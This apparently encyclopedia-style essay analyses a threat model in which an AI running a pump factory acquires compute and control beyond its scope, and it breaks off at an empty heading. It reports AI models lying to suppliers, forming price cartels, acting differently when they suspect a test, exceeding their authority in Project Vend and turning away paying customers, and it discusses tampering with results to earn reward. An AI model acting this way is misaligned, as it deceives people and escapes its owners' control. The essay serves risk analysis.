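# Catastrophic risk from a highly capable AI that runs a factory

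## The scenario of an AI that runs a factory

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often use threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a system could cause harm. In one, a company gives a single AI system the job of buying a factory's inputs, running its machines and shipping its goods. The system does this better than people could, and it keeps searching for improvements. The search leads it into situations that nobody tested. It obtains more computing power than its owner provided and gains control of machines that its owner never meant it to run, and the harm spreads to much of the world. The scenario descends from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips devotes the whole Earth to making them.

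The thought experiment doesn't specify who pays the AI's bills, which systems it can access, or how people respond when the first unusual order goes through. Any judgment of the risk depends on such details, so it helps to consider a specific factory.

### An ordinary week at the pump factory

The scenario is set in a fictional factory that has 200 machines and makes 40,000 pumps a month. An AI system, called the factory AI, makes the purchasing, manufacturing and shipping decisions, and people review few of them. It is allowed to spend up to $6 million a month on purchasing, or $150 a pump, and $50,000 a month on cloud computing, which means renting processors in someone else's data center. The factory AI is highly capable, meaning that it is better than skilled people at nearly all the planning, technical and commercial tasks in its job.

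In a normal week, the factory AI checks the order book and the stock count on Monday and orders 9,500 iron castings from a foundry, a few hundred more than it needs because some always crack. On Tuesday it schedules the machines. On Wednesday a bearing in one lathe runs hot, so the AI moves that lathe's work to four others and books a repair firm for the evening. On Thursday night it rents extra processors and simulates several thousand versions of next week's schedule. On Friday it compares quotes from trucking companies, books the freight and files a one-page summary, which the plant manager reads.

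Parts of this scenario predate Bostrom's paperclip example. *Optimizing Production Manufacturing using Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan and Theocharous, 1998), published five years earlier, applied reinforcement learning to transfer lines, where a part passes through a sequence of machines. Reinforcement learning trains software by having it try actions and scoring the results, and most of the terms used to describe the factory AI's week come from it.

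Hitachi's American research division used the same method for dispatching, which means choosing which waiting job a machine takes next. At each time step *t*, the program receives a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, performs an action *a<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. The design penalizes late jobs and, separately, finished jobs that sit in the warehouse.

In the pump factory, a *state* is the condition of the factory and its surroundings at a given moment. Wednesday afternoon's state includes the hot bearing, the castings in the yard and the weather on the freight route. An *action* is anything the AI does in response, such as placing an order, changing a machine setting or making a payment. The *reward* is the score that trainers use to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. Suppose they deduct five points for each day a pump is late and one point for each day it waits in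 the warehouse. Delivering 100 pumps two days late then loses 1,000 points, while finishing 300 pumps three days early loses 900, so training favors the early schedule. The score does not include the night shift's sleep or any effect on the neighbors.

The *objective* is what the system actually pursues, which may differ from both the reward and what the owner intends. In an ordinary week, a system that aims to ship sound pumps on time would behave much like one that aims to get the shipping records marked "on time", so the plant manager's Friday summary would not show which objective the system has.

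Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an *agent* as a system that identifies possible actions, estimates their consequences with a model of the world, scores them and selects one that scores high. The factory AI does this on Monday when it compares foundries. A program that only forecast demand and left the ordering to a clerk would not be an agent in this sense.

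*Compute* is computing power, meaning processors and the time for which someone can use them. At an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour, the monthly cloud budget buys 20,000 processor-hours, enough to run about 27 processors day and night. Moving one percent of the purchasing budget into the cloud account would more than double the factory AI's compute.

### Scope, access and reach

"What the AI controls" can mean several things, and arguments about this scenario go wrong when people confuse these meanings. *Scope* is what the owner intends the system to control, which at the pump factory is the 200 machines, the purchasing account and the freight bookings.

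*Access* is what the system's accounts and connections technically allow it to control. Suppose a technician set up the factory AI's login by copying the permissions of an older account, which could also start and stop the furnaces at a sister plant. The AI now has access to those furnaces even though they are outside its scope. Nobody chose to give it this access, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

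*Reach* is what the system can bring about through suppliers, contractors and other software. The factory AI has no login at the foundry, but if it offers 8% more per casting for quick delivery, the foundry's owner adds a Sunday shift and runs machines that would otherwise have been idle. An engineer could write a full list of the AI's access, but its reach is harder to list because it depends on what other people will agree to do for money.

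### How large a disaster

If a test rig burst at the pump factory and killed two workers, that would be an industrial accident. It would still be one if the whole site burned down, because the harm would be limited to one area and people outside it could send help. A global catastrophe is serious harm to a large fraction of the world's population, and human extinction is the death of everyone. The definition of a global catastrophe has no exact threshold, but a tenth of humanity would be more than 800 million people.

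*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also distinguishes existential risks, which are catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. A global catastrophe need not be existential, because the survivors might rebuild. The older literature mostly argues for existential catastrophe. For example, *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary from December 2014, describes the "malignant" failures in Bostrom's book as involving human extinction. The pump factory argument is only for global catastrophe, so someone could accept it while doubting that extinction would follow.

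### From paperclips to a factory manager

Writers often conflate two versions of the paperclip example. The earlier one appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The paper first uses paperclips to show that such an intellect could have an entirely arbitrary goal. It later describes how well-meaning programmers could mistakenly give a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, after which it transforms the Earth and then parts of space "into paperclip manufacturing facilities." The paper mentions factories only as a result of the catastrophe and does not describe an AI put in charge of one.

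The AI that manages a factory first appears in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy quotes the sentence, from page 123, about an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which uses up the Earth and then more and more of the universe to make them. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay on a computer game built around the idea, quotes the second half of the sentence in the same words. Later retellings have blended this text with the 2003 version. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom, describes the AI improving the output of a paperclip factory and then continues with the 2003 wording.

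Even in 2014 the factory matters little to the argument. It explains why somebody wanted paperclips, but the catastrophe results from the system's immense intelligence. A review of the book published in September 2014 on Fourmilab, a personal website, gives the setting more attention. In it, a paperclip factory installs a computing system to handle design, automate manufacturing and manage "acquisition and distribution of its products," which is very nearly the factory AI's job. But the review soon moves beyond the factory. The system becomes superintelligent, copies itself around the world overnight, manipulates financial markets and takes the planet apart with self-replicating machines. In the pump factory scenario, the AI has a similar job but makes no overnight leap. Any catastrophe has to come about more slowly, which makes the start of the scenario easier to believe but the scenario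 as a whole harder to complete.

Alongside the paperclip example, Bostrom's book describes an AI that turns the Solar System into computing material to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. The idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. The AI in the pump factory scenario has a manufacturing job, like the paperclip AI, but the first resource it gathers for that job is compute, as in the Riemann example, rather than matter in general.

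Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that either of Bostrom's scenarios would happen as described, but saw them as illustrating how a limited, innocent-looking goal can lead an agent to seek vast resources. It added that the danger comes from the flawed goal people gave the AI, not from the AI misunderstanding its instructions. The AI may pursue that goal even if it understands perfectly well what they meant.

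### Dewey's path to an accident

In the same year, Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, presented a version of the scenario as a four-step "catastrophic accident pathway" in his slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). First, a system has extremely powerful inference and planning. Second, somebody accidentally misuses it. Third, the system adopts convergent instrumental goals, which are things worth seeking for almost any further purpose, such as more resources or its own survival (the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier called them "drives"). Fourth, there are global side effects, including the spread of infrastructure and the "neutralization" of threats.

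At the pump factory, the accidental misuse could be an ordinary instruction to cut late deliveries to zero, with no mention of cost. More compute would improve the schedule, so obtaining compute becomes an instrumental goal. The fourth step is much larger than the others. Dewey treated it as an open question, and one of his research questions was whether such goals could be kept from having global effects.

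On his next slide, he claims only that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses. The slide gives no figures, but the reasoning is ordinary probability. If each use carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000 per factory per year and 10,000 factories run such systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is about 63%.

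If *p* is zero, the risk is zero however many factories there are. The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant and that factories fail independently. Owners learn from near misses, which should lower *p* over time. Factories that run copies of the same AI tend to fail together, which lowers the chance that any fail in a given year but means more of them fail in a year when any do.

*The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) excerpts an essay in which Dewey explains the underlying worry. He wrote that an AI system could do many tasks better if it took control of physical resources that people would prefer to use in other ways. The result, he wrote, could be "global catastrophe or even human extinction."

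### The argument in six premises

With these pieces in place, the case for taking the pump factory seriously comes down to six premises.

1. Firms will give one AI system wide authority over purchasing, manufacturing and shipping.
2. The system will enter novel states, meaning states that its training and testing did not cover or that its designers did not foresee. Exploration, which is taking or considering unfamiliar actions to find out whether they work better, will lead it into some of them.
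3. In some novel states its objective will depart from the owner's intention.
4. More compute will serve that objective.
5. The system can obtain compute and can control machines outside its scope.
6. Its gains can outrun people's efforts to correct it and can grow to a global scale.

The first premise is a forecast about business, and evidence about what firms buy and what contracts they sign can settle it. The fourth does not assume ill will, since even a factory AI with exactly the right objective could use more processors. The last two use "can" where the others use "will," so the six together show at most that a catastrophe is possible. Showing that it is likely would require estimates of how often each step would happen, and something like Dewey's point about many uses.

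*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a broader argument in the same way, as a chain of premises to which a reader can assign probabilities. Someone who gives each of six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 26% for the whole chain. At 50% each, the result is under 2%, which is still not small for harm on this scale.

Critics of the paperclip story have mostly objected to its later steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objected that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and that people who imagine an AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto machines. This is a reason to doubt that a factory AI would crave power. It is a weaker objection to premise 4, which requires only that compute be useful for making pumps.

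In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) models a paperclip AI that may hold back from developing powerful new capabilities, because it could fail to control them, just as people could fail to control it, and lose its resources to them. That would weaken premise 6. But the result depends on how AIs improve themselves, and it doesn't seem to cover a factory AI that only rents more processors to run its existing scheduler.

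*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a market mechanism instead. Other parties would propose actions that stop further paperclip production. The mechanism would select those actions after weighing everyone's bids, and would charge each bidder for the loss its choice imposes on the others. This would work at the pump factory as long as the AI's actions pass through the mechanism, but according to Premise 5, some of them might not.

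A local disaster requires fewer and weaker premises. The first three are enough if the factory AI meets an unfamiliar fault, keeps pursuing its output figure and bursts the test rig. The first can even be weaker than stated, since the AI needs authority over only one dangerous machine. If the accident comes from a plain error, with the right objective in a familiar state, premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary too. If the furnaces across the road explode instead, the second half of premise 5 is also needed. No local disaster requires premise 6, so even a long record of factory accidents would be evidence about the early premises but not about that one. Premise 6 is also where the scenario comes closest to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's story of an automated industry that slips out of human control.

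## What authority a factory AI would hold

Premise 1 is that firms will give one AI system wide authority over purchasing, manufacturing and shipping. A typical plant splits that authority among several kinds of software, each with its own logins and usually its own department. What an AI could do with a login varies greatly from one kind to the next.

### The layers of factory software

Business planning software stores the order book, the stock records, the list of approved suppliers and the ledger, and it issues purchase orders. A purchase order is only a record, but it commits the firm to pay and sets people to work, as when the pump factory orders 9,500 castings and a foundry melts iron to make them. An AI with authority at this layer can move money, take on debts and choose whom the factory deals with, but it can't run the machines.

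Scheduling software turns the orders into a plan for each machine. It is often part of a larger package for managing production. The engineering company Siemens says such a package can run a fully automated process while people monitor it remotely and respond to alerts. An AI with authority over scheduling would decide which pumps to make first, how hard to run each machine and when to stop it for repair. Skipping a bearing change to save an afternoon may wreck a lathe later.

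Machine controllers are small industrial computers wired to motors, valves and heaters. They read sensors and adjust the machine many times a second. An AI that can change their settings can hurt someone by making a furnace hotter or a spindle faster, unless a separate safety system stops the machine.

Warehouse software tracks where goods are and releases them for dispatch, and freight software books the trucks. An AI with authority over both can send anything in the building to any address a driver will accept. Reversing a wrong delivery may take weeks and require a lawyer, far longer than the minute it takes to correct a ledger entry.

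The consultancy EY treats planning, warehousing and production as separate domains of "lights-out" operation, meaning that nobody is on site. In its account, people oversee the software and handle exceptions. A firm could automate all three domains and still have three separate systems with no common budget.

### What changes when one system has all of them

An AI that controls purchasing, production and shipping at a pump factory can buy castings, make them into pumps, sell the pumps, and start again with more money than it had. Purchasing authority alone would only let it stockpile castings, and shipping authority alone would only let it empty the warehouse once.

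Suppose a pump sells for $210 and costs $190 to make, with $150 going on purchases and $40 on wages, power and everything else. The factory then spends $7.6 million a month and makes a profit of $800,000. If all the profit went back into production, output would double in about seven months. In practice, the 200 machines would reach capacity and the factory would run out of customers well before then. The profit also belongs to the owner, and the factory AI's purchasing limit stays at $6 million however well it does. The AI could keep using profits to expand production only if the owner let the limit rise with sales, which is a normal thing to do for a manager who makes money.

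Joining the layers also removes a check. In ordinary bookkeeping, a clerk pays an invoice only if it matches both the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The check works because different people produce the documents. If the factory AI places the order, records the delivery and approves the payment, all three records can match even if the castings never arrived. This could happen without any dishonesty if the AI mistakenly believed they had been delivered.

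### Factories that run without staff

Factories without workers predate the AI systems that might manage them. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened its first fully automated line in 2001, and by 2003 its plant at Mount Fuji ran unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day, according to VnExpress's *No lights, no workers*. People still do preventive maintenance, high-level programming and what Industrial Automation India calls strategic supervision.

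The best-known recent example is a phone factory run by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Xiaomi advertised a rate of one phone every second, but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives the real rate as about one every 3.15 seconds, or ten million a year. SlashGear puts automation across the whole line at 81%, while New Atlas quotes the company's claim that "100% of the key processes are automated." Both can be true if supervision and maintenance don't count as key processes. At Xiaomi's car plant, more than 700 robots make a car every 76 seconds.

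These plants are weak evidence for premise 1. They show that machines can make complicated goods with few people nearby, but Fanuc did this in 2003 without a highly capable AI. A production line can run without workers while people still choose the suppliers and sign the contracts. Siemens considers a lights-out factory easy to set up for one standard product on a fixed schedule but harder as variants multiply, and it suggests that many manufacturers may do better to automate only some areas. The pump factory, which makes a steady 40,000 pumps a month, is close to the easy case.

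### AI systems that run a shop

The fullest public records of AI systems that buy, price and sell come from businesses much smaller than a factory. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business run by a language model, which orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but doing them all for a long time is difficult, and one run takes more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed, when it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

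Petersson also said the vending machine simulation matters because many dangerous scenarios require an AI to acquire capital, and the simulation measures how well it can. This is directly relevant to the pump factory.

The company he co-founded, Andon Labs, later made the test harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with $16,484, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that the test's designers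 once estimated a good strategy would make.

Some of the money comes from conduct that an owner might not want. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed deliberate invention. By that standard, all three models in the title lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of the three, so a high score did not require deceit.

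Some models fixed prices in a version of the test where several models run machines at the same location. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5, its successor, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

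Simulations are also less reliable when the model recognizes the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in November. It recalled details of the published paper, and when a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected that the event was staged. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result. Even so, the model's score may be a poor guide to how it would run a foundry it believed to be real.

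### Project Vend

A real shop avoids some of that trouble. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. It had no body, so Anthropic told it that people at Andon Labs would restock and inspect the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

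The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It agreed to stop the discounts but resumed them within days. From March 31 to April 1, 2025, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this.

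*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. A third AI that only made custom merchandise did well, partly because its job was clearly separate.

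Claudius also tried to do things nobody had authorized. After a report of shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It and the chief executive were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. None of this cost much, because Anthropic let only a person make payments. Even Claudius therefore lacked the authority that premise 1 describes.

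Andon Labs has since gone further, and Petersson described to Fortune (2026) AI agents that hire staff and manage supply chains. He also said the Anthropic machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring," and he doubted people could do much better. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's project, however, and other ventures have gone worse. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it.

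The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed most of the human help. In it, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. On November 30, 2026, three of the strongest public models started five businesses each and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but made no sales. It turned away paying customers and asked for human help 21 times.

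Three days is a short time to build a business from nothing, and few people would have made a profit either. The factory AI would have an easier start, since the pump factory already has customers, suppliers and an order book. But it would also have to deal with 200 machines that wear out, a problem that an AI running a vending machine doesn't have. The trials show that by December 2026 someone could hand an AI authority over both buying and selling, and that it would still make expensive mistakes. They don't show how the same models would handle production.

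### A simulated factory

*Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) recommends testing AI agents in Factorio, a video game in which players mine ore, lay conveyor belts and build ever larger automated factories. Players measure a factory by its "science per minute," the rate at which it produces the items needed to unlock new technology. Novices reach up to about 30, and advanced players reach 200 to 1,000 or more.

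A high rate in calm conditions would be weak evidence of good management, so Kant proposes an evaluator, either a person or another AI, that can cut off a supply, bring down the power grid or change the goal partway through the game. Other versions could add markets, where agents buy and sell materials, negotiate and sign contracts. Kant is concerned with the tension between efficiency and adaptability. Tuning a factory perfectly for one product removes the slack it needs to adapt to changes, but keeping plenty of slack wastes money when conditions stay the same.

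Kant divides the work into five levels, borrowed from management theory: the machines themselves, coordination, present efficiency, planning for the future, and overall purpose and limits, such as how much pollution to allow. In the pump factory, a test along these lines might put one agent in charge of purchasing, scheduling and freight, withhold a third of the castings in week three, and count how many sound pumps still ship on time. It could then repeat the shortage with a separate agent for each function. The difference in output would estimate how much combining authority in one agent adds, which is the number most needed to assess premise 1.

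Kant anticipates the objection that a game leaves out much of physics and all of the regulators. He answers that resource management and trade-offs are easier to see without those complications, and that industry-specific tests can cover the rest. This seems right for planning skill, but a game would not reveal much about how an AI treats suppliers it could deceive or operates machines that could injure people.

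### Specialized machines and specialized services

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that advanced automation needs anything like a single general worker. In *Toward deep automation*, he compares a thousand general-purpose robots, each doing a job of a thousand motions, with a chain of a thousand simple devices that each make one motion. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces a thousand times more for the same money. On this view, AI would mainly design such machines cheaply rather than operate robot hands. Drexler has similarly argued that, in software, many narrow AI services could together do the work that people imagine a single general agent doing.

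The argument about machines is persuasive but doesn't refute premise 1, because one system could still direct all of the pump factory's specialized machines. The argument about services is a stronger objection, because one service could buy castings, another could schedule lathes and a third could book trucks, each with a small budget and no authority over the others. Project Vend offers some support for this argument, since its merchandise agent did well with a narrow job.

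The services' plans can conflict. On Wednesday the bearing runs hot and the scheduling service cuts Thursday's output by 300 pumps, but the purchasing service has already accepted a full load of castings, and the freight service has paid for a truck that will now leave partly empty. The services can share their plans, but a person or a program still has to decide which plan to change. If a person decides, the factory has to wait for them. A program that made these decisions would hold much of the authority that Drexler's design was meant to divide. His alternative depends on limiting what the coordinating software can do, for example by letting it settle conflicts over timing but not move money between budgets. Separate services also offer less protection if they all run on copies of one model, as Claudius and its chief executive did.

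### People with short-horizon AI

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raised a different doubt in 2022. They accepted that AI would surpass people at many technical tasks, but argued that most of the benefit would come from systems with short-term goals, which make things people can judge on their merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. If so, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers would be at little disadvantage against a company run entirely by an AI that plans years ahead.

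Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A better forecaster beats a simple rule by a wide margin when predicting tomorrow's weather, but by almost nothing when predicting the weather on a date next year, and they expected business strategy to work the same way. They also cited intelligence test scores from the Swedish army, in which chief executives were not the highest-scoring group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because boards choose executives for many qualities besides intelligence. Selecting on any of those qualities lowers the average intelligence of those chosen, even if more intelligence would have made each one better at the job.

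The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that resources and technology accumulate rather than fluctuating around an average as weather does. Barak answered that the accumulation is the predictable part, and that a fairly simple rule can capture it. In a factory, it is easy to see that owning more machines will help, even though nobody can predict which foundry will fail in three years.

Paul Christiano accepted several of their points but not the claim that short-horizon systems would remain enough. He replied that an owner can train an AI by scoring it on how sensible its work looks to a reviewer or on what happens when the work is used. Scoring by results probably produces a more useful system, but it also rewards the AI for tampering with the results. The natural remedy is to wait longer before giving the score.

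The owner of the pump factory might first score the AI's schedule each Friday by the share of pumps shipped on time. The AI learns to skip maintenance, because the effects don't show by Friday. The owner notices and switches to quarterly scores, and then, after a run of pumps fail in their tenth month, to yearly scores that include warranty claims. Each change is good management, but each also trains the AI to plan further ahead, so the factory could end up with a long-horizon AI without anyone intending it. Christiano also suggested that long-term goals could arise even from training on short tasks, because an AI with such a goal might perform well to protect that goal.

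The reply shows how an AI could come to plan over long horizons, but not that such an AI would outperform people with good tools. But Barak and Edelman's argument is about how far ahead a system plans, while premise 1 is about how many things it controls. A factory AI that planned only a month ahead could still buy, make and ship goods. Their argument is a stronger objection to premise 6, which requires an AI to stay ahead of people who are trying to correct it and have capable AI of their own.

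### Whether firms would choose a single system

Saving on managers' salaries is a poor reason to hand a factory over to an AI, because the owner can easily afford to have managers review its decisions. If the AI makes 400 decisions a day and a manager needs three minutes to review each, the work takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time managers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $250,000 a year, compared with $72 million of purchases.

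Delay is a better reason to let the AI act without approval. A supplier's offer may last an hour, and a hot bearing can't wait for a manager to get out of a meeting. Waiting for approval means missing bargains and making repairs too late, and this disadvantage grows as the AI gets faster and the factory's rivals drop their own approvals. An AI that controls several departments may also find savings that no single department would see, such as paying more for castings that need less machining. Kant points to Apple's own processors and SpaceX's reusable rockets as gains that came from teams in charge of an entire system. Reviewers may also stop paying attention, and after a year in which they have approved 99.8% of the AI's orders, the owner will question whether approvals are needed.

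A firm's auditors, insurers and lenders, however, all have reasons to dislike a single system that both orders goods and confirms their arrival. The firm's existing software also comes from several vendors, each of which would rather sell an agent for its own layer. Anthropic expects that firms will use an imperfect AI manager if it is competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases. That suggests adoption will begin with decisions where mistakes cost little and can be reversed, and a firm could stop there.

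Premise 1 would look doubtful if firms with highly capable AI kept separate budgets and human approval of payments for years without losing business to firms that had dropped them. It would also look doubtful if, in tests like Kant's, narrow services with a human coordinator came within a percent or two of a single agent's output, even after a sudden shortage. The spending limits that firms set for their AI systems would be useful evidence, particularly whether owners raise them after a good year and lower them again after a bad one.

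## Exploration and states nobody has tested

Suppose each of the pump factory's 200 machines is running, idle or broken. That alone allows 3<sup>200</sup> combinations, a number with 96 digits, so the factory is almost always in a state it has never been in before. Cohen and Hutter (2020) also argue, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice.

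Premise 2 is true as stated, but most new combinations don't matter. For example, a scheduler that has only seen lathe 41 running and lathe 42 idle will cope with the reverse. The premise matters only when a new state changes what the AI should do, and it becomes worrying when the factory can't get out of that state.

### Untrained, unforeseen and self-made states

An *untrained* state is one that the system's training and testing left out, even though its designers may have known about it. The people who trained the factory AI knew that floods happen, but their data contained no week when a flood closed both the freight route and the road to the foundry. They could fix this by adding such weeks to the training or by writing a rule for them.

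An *unforeseen* state is one that the designers did not think of. Training may still have covered it by accident, since old factory records contain many entries that nobody has read, such as those from a month when two suppliers merged and sent every invoice twice. If training missed it too, nobody has prepared for it. Designers can't write a rule for a state they haven't imagined, so they have to rely on general precautions, such as a relief valve that opens at high pressure whatever the cause.

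A *self-made* state exists only because of what the system did. For example, a factory AI might pay a small foundry 8% extra for quick delivery every month until the foundry drops its other customers. One late payment would then bankrupt the foundry, and no foundry in the training records was in that position. Similarly, in the vending machine simulations, a model misread a delivery schedule and then had to run the business in a situation its own mistake had produced.

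States that the AI creates through its own actions are the hardest to test in advance, because the tester would have to predict what the AI will do. Records of how people ran the factory cover the states that people's decisions led to. The owner is paying for an AI that makes different decisions, but the more its decisions differ from people's, the less those records help.

High capability can both reduce and increase the risk. A system that understands foundries and floods can reason through many unfamiliar states better than a plant manager could. But it can also bring about states that a weaker system could not reach, and it may skillfully pursue the wrong goal in them, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

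### Waymo and the closed lanes

Driverless taxis have met unusual conditions in public, where other people could film them. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard." Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

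Road closures were a known problem before the November incursion. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that similar incidents happened on May 18, and that Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities that month to improve how the cars respond to construction zones. Waymo recalled cars in June because some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The department said the November incursion came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions."

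Days after the ban, Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes them to closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls affected all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and that some had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

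*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion process, which includes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. The cars still failed repeatedly in a kind of state that Waymo had identified and tried to fix. Road closures can take many forms, and training that covers some of them may not cover the next one a car meets. This supports the first half of premise 2, that systems will enter states their training did not properly cover. The three cars in the same closure are also a small example of copies failing together.

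The case doesn't support the concern about exploration, because nobody has reported that the cars were trying anything out. They were doing their ordinary work when the road changed. The harm stayed small, partly because each car drives only itself and partly because a state agency could see the problem and stop the service. Waymo must now show the department that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Many of the factory AI's strange states, by contrast, would arise inside a private building or under a private contract, where no outside agency is watching.

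### Trying things in the world and in a model

The factory AI can explore by *physical trial*, which means trying something unfamiliar, such as ordering from a new foundry or running a lathe faster than anyone has run it. It can also *search inside a model*, predicting and comparing the results of many actions before it carries out any. It does this on Thursday nights, when it simulates several thousand schedules.

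Waymo uses simulation heavily for the same reason. Waymo (2026) presented a model that generates artificial driving scenes, including a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and palm trees covered in snow. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes the company as saying this lets it explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet," and reports nearly 200 million real driverless miles and billions of virtual ones. Waymo can simulate these scenes without hurting anyone, but its cars still drove into a real closure in November, although it had the simulator in February.

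Errors in a model do more damage when a system uses it to choose among many options. Suppose the factory AI simulates 5,000 schedules that would all perform equally well, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1%. The schedule with the best prediction will look about 3.7% better than it is, because it had the most favorable error of the 5,000. With only 50 schedules, the figure would be about 2.2%. Predictions about unusual schedules also tend to have larger errors, because the model has less data on similar ones, so an unusual schedule is more likely to be ranked first.

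An AI that searches for schedules only in simulation can still put the factory into untested states. The search can jump straight to a combination of speeds, coolants and shift patterns that no factory has used, whereas an engineer who raises a spindle's speed by 2% at a time stays close to conditions the factory has already run under. When the AI runs the best schedule it found, it is therefore carrying out a physical trial, even though it chose the schedule as its best option and not as an experiment.

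### The UCB1 rule

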